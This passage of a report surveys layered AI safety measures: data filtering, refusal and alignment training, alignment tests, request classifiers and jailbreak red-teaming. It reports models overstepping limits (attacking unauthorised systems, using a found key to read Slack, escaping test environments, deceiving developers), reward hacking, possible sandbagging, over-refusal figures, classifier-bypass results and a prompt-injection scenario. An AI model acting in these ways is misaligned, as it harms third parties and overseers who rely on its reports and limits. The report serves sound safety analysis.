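A model can also answer from a document it has just read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, could stop this. But no defence they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

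This matters more as models gain search tools. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser in their biology tests because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved the results. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the information through a search tool could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is good when the danger lies in a single fact, but less convincing when the hard part is understanding a paper or working out why an experiment failed, since a model with good general knowledge of biology could help with both.

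This weakness could even be useful for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model and keeping it in a database that only trusted users can open.

### The cost to legitimate science

A perfect filter for dangerous knowledge may not exist, because the same virology helps people make vaccines and weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, classification errors and damage to data quality as reasons filtering large datasets is difficult. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology.

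The reassuring results on ordinary abilities are incomplete where one would expect filtering to do the most damage. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with school- and college-level questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the dangerous questions, so their tests don't measure how much a virologist would lose. In the protein models, performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed, but the largest losses were on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. A filter that stops someone from designing a virus would also hinder research on treatments.

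Instead of filtering, developers can let the model learn the subject but confine that knowledge to a part of the network they can delete afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared the two methods on a model trained on Wikipedia. Suppressing biology more thoroughly by filtering required removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment too. For the same loss of biology knowledge, confinement did less damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects. Maiwald and colleagues note that confinement can also produce two models from one training run, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everybody else.

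### Changing pretraining data to improve alignment

The methods described above limit a model's knowledge. Developers can also choose pretraining data to influence how a model tends to behave. Chen and colleagues suggested removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, so that models would be less able to do so and less likely to try.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a broader version of this idea. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary data and another from data without most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of the training text. Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers had based the invented documents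 on some of these questions but not on others.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions used for the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by only four percentage points at most. The benefit lasted through later training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

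However, the experiment had the models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. The models were too small to attempt such tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's improved alignment partly to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed other parts of the training, including how it grades the model's behaviour, so this comparison does not show how much the pretraining data contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

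### Why the frameworks rarely mention filtering

Of the three labs' frameworks, only OpenAI's names the filtering of dangerous knowledge. None of the labs explains why, but timing is a likely reason. The frameworks mostly work by testing a model and adding safeguards once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. By then pretraining is over, and filtering the data would mean training the model again. Starting to filter partway through pretraining isn't a good substitute, since *DETER* reports that Rathi and Radford's method worked less well when they began it later.

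The way labs measure risk may also hide filtering. If filtering works, the model does worse on tests of dangerous knowledge and may never reach the capability level at which the framework requires safeguards. The filter's effect then appears in the results as a lack of capability. Google also lists only measures that a particular capability level makes necessary, so its list could leave out a filter that it routinely applies to all its models.

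Filtering is also harder to adjust than other layers. Anthropic can often update a classifier within days, but a document that slips through the filter affects the model until the next pretraining run. The frameworks cover cyberattacks as well as weapons, while the experiments described here dealt with biology, chemistry, medicine and weapons knowledge. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a filter that removed it would probably make the model worse at programming, one of its most valuable uses.

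## Training models to refuse and to stay within bounds

Developers can train a model to withhold any dangerous knowledge it still has. This refusal training is meant to prevent misuse. Alignment training, which happens at the same stage, shapes what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For example, it should stop a coding agent from using a password without authorisation.

A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and poor at staying within bounds on its own, or the reverse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate metrics for robustness to misuse and for risky behaviour that the model starts by itself. Refusals are also easier to test, because a lab can send the model exactly the text that an attacker would send. To test unprompted behaviour, the lab has to invent a whole situation, and the model may notice that it isn't real.

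### Refusing dangerous requests

In the simplest form of refusal training, a model learns to answer harmless requests and decline harmful ones. This works badly for requests that could be either. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a celebration or building explosives. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began training for "safe completions", which judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. The model should help as much as it can within the safety limits.

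Models also have to keep refusing when users try to jailbreak them. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks and other malicious instructions, and trains its main models to resist them. It has also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so a security engineer and a suspected criminal can get different answers to the same question. The stricter boundary applies only after OpenAI has flagged an account, so a criminal who has not yet done anything suspicious gets the standard one.

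OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real improvement may be smaller, because OpenAI builds jailbreak tests by having attacker models look for ways past earlier GPT models, so it expects those models to score badly. But Astra learned more than the specific attacks used in training. For the fixed tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, and Astra still refused at high rates. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns.

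OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests without its classifiers, so they measure only one layer. That layer would not be enough alone, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be almost 60%. Real attempts are not independent, and an unsafe answer may still be useless to the attacker, but persistence clearly matters. OpenAI's multi-turn test accounts for it by passing a model only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

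In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violated Anthropic's rules and refused only 0.08% of harmless ones. The 98.76% figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 91.5% because Anthropic's test did not use jailbreaks written by an attacker model.

Newer Claude models have not improved on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. Opus 5.5 handled longer conversations about biological weapons better, but those about surveillance and influence operations worse. As an agent without production safeguards, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. In cyber tests of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic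 found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

Some of the refusals users see come from instructions given to the model rather than from training. Anthropic says that safety instructions at the start of each conversation in its chat product made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without them. Developers who build on the API without such instructions get a somewhat weaker safety layer.

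Google DeepMind's 2025 technical paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence describes safety post-training as teaching a model not to fulfil harmful requests, and adds that the model must also resist jailbreaks. Neither the paper nor Google's framework gives a refusal rate to compare with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Writing down how a model should behave

Before alignment training, a lab has to define good behaviour, which Anthropic does in a public constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. The revised Spec has five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care.

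In that revision, OpenAI made the rule about controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets this change but mentions the view that it makes little difference, given what users could already do.

Anthropic plans to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version, so outsiders can compare Claude's behaviour with a fairly recent text. Anthropic makes the same comparison in its automated alignment assessments, in which an auditing model sets up situations and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Adherence to the constitution is a core metric in these assessments. Anthropic also examines models' internal activations (interpretability) and tests its safety arguments on models it has deliberately trained to be misaligned.

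Anthropic's extra check of its training data against the constitution found nothing new, but its search of Claude Mythos 5's training records found that the model had argued its way around a constraint in about 2% to 3% of exercises. In the most common type of case, the model reasoned that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests would not detect it.

### Training a model to stop

That behaviour is related to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. If a task has a flaw that lets the model cheat, the training can reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks with such flaws. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while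 Anthropic's production models never did.

Anthropic therefore tries to remove flawed exercises and adds others that reward restraint. For example, it makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic had a few of these exercises ready when it trained Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with them and one without, and released the second. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. The two versions differed slightly on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, using a broader set of exercises. It measured biased reasoning,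 which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with the task, on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

This case shows how a lab can weaken a training layer without noticing. The benefit to users was immediately obvious, but the harm to alignment was too small for the tests of the time to distinguish from noise.

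OpenAI trains its models on many varied examples of how the Model Spec applies in practice, including how to use common sense as an agent. OpenAI says its training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also teaches Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which sets out when to ask the user before doing something consequential, such as making a purchase.

Both companies depend on graders that can recognise bad behaviour, and recognising it becomes harder as models do work that people cannot easily check. To address this, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems. In a debate, for example, one copy of a model points out flaws in another's answer and a person decides which is right. The aim is to judge the model's output as well as a person could if they fully understood why the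 model had produced it. Developers can then use these judgements in training. The method would help with reward hacking only if the critic model found the flaws and the human judge could follow the argument.

Anthropic has also tested whether AI can design alignment training. It asked Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its normal alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This could make alignment training much cheaper. But if so few examples almost match the full training on these tests, the tests may be easy to satisfy, or may miss much of what the full training achieves. Anthropic calls such tests "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and did not check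 whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

### How well Astra stays within bounds

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether models stay within their permissions. The test uses ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a secret called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. This decoy was easier to reach than the real flag but still took substantial effort. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs (56% in OpenAI's earlier post). Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned exercise in only 1.3% of runs.

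The table compares this result with those from OpenAI's other tests. OpenAI ran the decoy, reviewer and warning tests without production safeguards. Sol's results in those three tests are at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys in hacking exercises | Attacking systems outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Rejection by an automatic reviewer | Retrying the action or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
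| Warnings and access errors at work | Looking for a way around them | 64% | 19% |
| Office tasks, without the confirmation policy | Unauthorised purchases, data leaks and similar outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Message board with improper instructions | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the reviewer and warning tests after it finished training Astra, so it cannot have trained the model on them. It also says it built no training exercises to match the decoy test. The improvement therefore probably extends beyond the situations in Astra's training. Astra still looked for a way around ordinary warnings in almost a fifth of runs, although the stakes were mostly low.

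Astra also sometimes failed in the simulation of internal coding tasks, although it received about half as many serious flags as Sol. OpenAI replayed each of the 54,218 tasks up to the last step and let Astra continue with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases. In one, Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it edited a script so it could deploy unreviewed code. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol.

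Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By a common statistical rule, zero cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about one in 18,000, which could mean many cases for a product with millions of users. This estimate holds only if the monitor would recognise such a case and Astra behaves the same way outside the simulation.

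The UK AI Security Institute found behaviour that seems to conflict with the zero in the decoy test. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra sometimes sent malicious code to simulated open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. It seems to follow written limits much better than limits it has to infer, so the zero in the decoy test cannot be generalised to all hacking exercises.

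These results also don't guarantee that later models will be well aligned, even within the same family. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

### What Anthropic's audits missed

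Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models before, but had never tested them on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

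Anthropic replayed parts of the records with altered evidence to find out why the models had acted as they did. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but proceeded as if it had permission. It took action against the target in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, but Opus 4.7, like Astra, responded to explicit limits. A notice prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23%, and a forceful note in the instructions reduced it to zero.

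Mythos 5 was more worrying. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. As the evidence against this grew stronger, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In programming and engineering tasks that required a model to cross the boundary of its test environment to finish, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The problem therefore extends beyond hacking, although the newer models are clearly better.

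The zero in OpenAI's decoy test and these rates of about 30% come from different tests, so they don't show that Astra is better aligned than Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's auditing model adapts its approach to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates, while OpenAI's decoys are two fixed services. A fair comparison would require running the same test on both companies' models.

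Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low previously. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that the company still considered high-stakes risks low when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Smaller violations have also occurred outside deliberate alignment tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers these much less severe.

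### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Test results can therefore make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions at rates of about 30%, but only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. This makes the rates less alarming but doesn't completely excuse the behavior. Mythos 5 gave the same justification in a real incident and was wrong. Anthropic suggests that training so often in simulations may make models too ready to assume they are in one.

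Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that Astra's better results do not depend only on recognising tests, but the method detects suspicion only when a model writes it down, and Astra often writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

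Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found suspicion far more often in its tests of Astra, in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. In one of these tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo wrote that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment in either direction, as Transformer reported. Models can also hide their abilities. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably not catch Astra secretly underperforming in a test.

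One response is to make tests more realistic. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, another model had to pick the real record from a pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Interpretability might reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even when it does not write this down, but the evidence so far is limited. In the Mythos 5 incident, interpretability gave only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues, partly from its alignment assessment, that it has not missed severe misalignment, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

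Behavioural tests are better at finding particular failures and comparing models under the same conditions than at showing that a model is safe. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them, then restricts their use for an initial period before making them more widely available as coding agents. During that period, OpenAI can observe the model doing real work, although the model may still detect that it is being monitored.

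## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Refusal training leaves the decision to the same model that an attacker is trying to persuade. A classifier adds a separate check by scoring how likely a request or answer is to involve dangerous help. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system blocks the request or stops the answer. An attacker then has to get the main model to help and also keep the classifier's score below the threshold.

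### What a classifier reads

An input classifier reads the request before the main model begins to answer. This is the earliest the system can stop an attack, but some requests look harmless until the reply is visible. An output classifier reads the answer, so it checks what the model reveals, whatever trick the user tried. Labs run it while the model is still writing, because a check only at the end would either make every user wait or let an attacker read the answer before the system blocked it.

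An answer can also be ambiguous by itself. An instruction to heat a mixture for two hours could be part of a recipe or of a procedure for making a chemical weapon. An exchange classifier therefore evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

Some newer classifiers use the main model's activations instead of text. Activations are large sets of numbers that the model produces as it works, and they represent what it is processing. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. It may also detect some disguised requests, because the main model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer. However, a probe's weights fit one particular model, so developers normally have to train a new probe for each new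 model.

All of these classifiers have trouble detecting a dangerous project that a user splits into harmless-looking requests. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on Anthropic's report, the company gives this as a reason for moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic can then look for patterns across many requests, which is a job for offline monitoring rather than a classifier that has to decide immediately.

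### Choosing a threshold

Every classifier misses some dangerous exchanges and blocks some harmless ones (false positives). As with data filtering, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false positives. The table shows this trade-off with invented numbers for a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous exchanges caught | False-positive rate | Dangerous exchanges missed per day | Harmless exchanges blocked per day |
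|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 200 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 50 | 50,000 |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 500,000 |

At the middle threshold, the classifier wrongly blocks only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. But because harmless exchanges are so much more common than dangerous ones, it blocks about 50,000 harmless exchanges a day and 950 dangerous ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes.

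The mistakes also fall mostly on a few people. A biological weapons classifier will hardly ever block someone planning a holiday, so its overall false-positive rate understates how often it wrongly blocks a virologist. Suppose that one million of the 100 million exchanges are about biology and that all 50,000 false positives are among them. The classifier then wrongly blocks 5% of the exchanges about biology, even though its overall false-positive rate is 0.05%.

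Anthropic has had to make this trade-off with its recent models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) calls the biology classifiers that Anthropic imposed around the release of Mythos 5 "draconian". Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models during 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

### Why labs use a cheap stage before a costly one

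Using a large classifier to read every exchange would mean running a second large model on every harmless conversation. Labs can avoid most of this extra compute by having a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the large one uses 50, and the small one passes on 2% of exchanges. The average is then 2 units per exchange instead of 50.

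The two stages need different thresholds. A false alarm by the small classifier uses only a little extra computing, because the large one can still clear the exchange, but a miss is final because the large one never receives the exchange. It therefore makes sense to set the first threshold low and leave finer distinctions to the second stage.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) describes Anthropic's original system, which used two classifiers. One screened the answer as the main model generated it and was effective against many common universal jailbreaks. The other screened the request and could detect attempts to get around the first.

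The name refers to a set of written rules, separate from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company turns these rules into a classifier. Anthropic first sorts uses of its models into three categories: prohibited, clearly permissible, and potentially permissible but relevant to the threat. It then generates artificial requests and answers in each category and fine-tunes language models on them to block the harmful exchanges and allow the permitted ones. Most of the difficult decisions probably fall in the third category, because legitimate research and weapons work can look alike.

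This method lets Anthropic respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples, without first collecting real attacks. But good results on artificial examples may not carry over to real use. When Chen and colleagues worked on data filtering, a classifier that did best on artificial documents failed to improve the filter in practice. To make the classifiers more robust and reduce false positives, Anthropic's researchers added altered versions of their examples and large collections of harmless text.

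Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not intend them to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, although they often blocked them. It expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead".

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, January 2026) describes a more robust version that uses less compute. Its exchange classifiers judge answers in context, because attackers had exploited the older system's judging of answers in isolation. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. The new version also combines linear probes with classifiers that read the text, so a jailbreak has to get past both kinds of detector.

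The new system needs 40 times less computing than the researchers' baseline, an exchange classifier. Both designs are of the newer kind, so the same saving may not apply relative to the 2025 system. The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic. This includes any correct refusals, so it wrongly blocked at most 0.05% of traffic. The middle row of the table shows how many people even this low rate can affect on a large service.

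### What attackers achieved

Even a classifier that misses 20% of dangerous answers would have only about a one in ten million chance of missing ten in a row if its misses were independent. In practice they are not independent, because a trick that works on one question often works on others. This is why Anthropic's testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a domain.

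Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers to its first large test, which used an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic reported that in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of combined work, none of them found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would.

In a later public challenge, some people broke the system. Participants had to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader told them how complete each answer was. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. They spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none spent less than 33.

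A method that worked on several questions did not immediately work on the rest. Participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker would have no grader to confirm that an answer was correct. But 50 hours is not much for a determined group, and one successful person can share the method with many others.

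The jailbreaks also tended to make the answers worse. Anthropic counted the important details in the successful answers and in those of a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained fewer details on average. On the sixth question, for example, they scored 6.0, compared with 9.6 for the helpful-only model. Part of the difference is probably because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the test does not show how good the answers could have become with more work.

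These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from research versions of the classifiers. The versions Anthropic deployed are smaller and were designed to produce fewer false positives. Anthropic also found that some questions were much easier to jailbreak than others, so eight questions about chemical weapons may be a poor guide to how well a classifier protects against a biological threat.

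Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the newer system. Perez and Sharma report that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is a demanding definition of a successful attack, because someone who got seven detailed answers, or eight weaker ones, would count as having failed but might still have learned something dangerous.

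Anthropic later compared an automated system with its bug bounties, using the same eight questions against three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic reports that the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and matched it in the other. The automated system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

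This speed helps Anthropic's testing but is less reassuring about the classifiers. If an automated system can outdo the best bounty hunter within two days, a capable attacker might be able to build something similar. An outsider would presumably have a harder time, since Anthropic can block accounts that make repeated attempts. Beating the best human entry also does not establish how much dangerous detail the automated system obtained.

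Outside testers have found weaknesses too. thezvi reads the August Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July 2026, as showing that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is close to finding them all. The comparison with the bounties ended in September, so Anthropic's automated system may have narrowed the gap since then.

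thezvi also questions the focus on universal jailbreaks, because someone who is stuck at only one or two points in building a weapon may need just a single good answer. Anthropic considers such threats less likely, since anyone with weeks or months to spend would benefit more from repeated advice. Both arguments are plausible, and red-teaming cannot settle the matter because it depends on how people build weapons, not on how classifiers work.

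To limit help with cyberattacks, Anthropic offers almost the same model in two forms, with different classifiers. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader classifiers, as rud.is points out. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and restricted Mythos 5 to invited organisations. In the system card for both models, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anyone who broke them would be using a model with the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5.

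### OpenAI's and Google's classifiers

OpenAI also screens conversations about biology and cybersecurity in stages. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations.

Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests does not include the effect of classifiers. If classifiers blocked 90% of the remaining 8.5%, to use an invented figure, less than 1% of the requests would get through both layers. The real block rate has to be measured on requests that got past the model, because a disguise that gets a dangerous request past the model may also get it past a classifier. A classifier's score on ordinary harmful requests could therefore be misleadingly high.

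Google's framework does not list classifiers among its examples, but Google has worked on them for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) credits a Google team with adding probes to production versions of the model. The researchers also used a helpful-only version of Gemini. Such a version helps classifier research because a model that refuses most dangerous requests produces few dangerous answers to detect.

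The three labs therefore share at least one technique, probably because probes take so little compute to run. Their systems may still differ in strength, since a probe's accuracy depends on the examples developers used to train it and on where they set the threshold.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Red-teaming measures how well a classifier handles the traffic it receives, but cannot detect traffic that never reaches it. Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind in its Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers in May 2025, so the contractors' traffic was unprotected from the start.

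The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking help with a known type of biological or chemical weapon, which Anthropic treats separately from the design of new ones. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

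The cause was that traffic from the platforms carried a flag Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off the log of what they would have detected. Anthropic normally relies on later review to catch what its classifiers miss, but the same flag left reviewers without warnings, so the two layers were not independent. Reviewers could have found a dangerous conversation only by going back to the transcripts.

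Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in what the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tested the models with dangerous requests. Staff read the other 62 transcripts and a random sample of 30 from the exercises.

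They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations that could have had harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is meaningful evidence, but it leaves some doubt. If staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from the red-teaming exercises, they left more than 90% of them unread. A malicious contractor would have been hardest to recognise in those transcripts, because asking dangerous questions was part of the job. The brevity of the conversations is also only partly reassuring, because each person averaged about 2,700 exchanges, enough to spread a project over many short conversations. The best reason to believe Anthropic's conclusion may be that very few people want to build such weapons, and those who do would have had to know that the contractors'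 platforms lacked the classifiers.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. Its first Risk Report, published that month, had not considered the human feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. In May 2025, Anthropic had already listed consistent classifiers across environments, including those run by third parties, among its safeguards, but a lab can check for consistency only in the environments it remembers to include.

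An invented example shows why a better classifier would have helped so little. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it sees, but 2% of all traffic bypasses it. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, about 3% get through, two-thirds of them in the unfiltered traffic. Improving the classifier to block 99.9% would reduce the total to about 2.1%, while screening all traffic with the original classifier would reduce it to 1%. If attackers know about the bypass, they can send all their requests through it, however accurate the classifier is.

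thezvi makes a similar point. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had avoided them altogether instead of finding a jailbreak. Anthropic's report contains another example. In April 2026, the company learned that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, also without blocking biological classifiers, for about two weeks.

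Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web says no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Competitors may have no such gaps, or they may not have found or disclosed them.

Vetted customers can get exemptions from the classifiers, and some outside organisations test unreleased models with fewer cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that the company has asked all these testers to commit to best practices, because they lack the protection that comes with its generally released models.

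An exemption could also help someone who never received one. If an exempt customer runs an agent with broad internet access, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page and trick the agent into working on a biological weapon. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone could get meaningful help this way, according to rud.is. It argues that criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack other people's agents for free computing, yet no significant operation of this kind seems to have succeeded. The argument is weaker for an attacker who needs only a few dozen answers, because a small operation would be easier to run and harder to notice than large-scale hijacking.

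## Monitoring of users and of the models themselves

Classifiers usually judge one exchange at a time, whereas monitoring covers longer stretches of activity. Labs monitor users to find patterns of misuse across conversations and accounts, and they monitor models to find actions that nobody authorised. A criminal's requests may reveal a plan, but a coding agent may go beyond its task even when the user's requests are innocent, so labs have to look for evidence in the agent's actions and chain of thought.

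### Monitors that can also block

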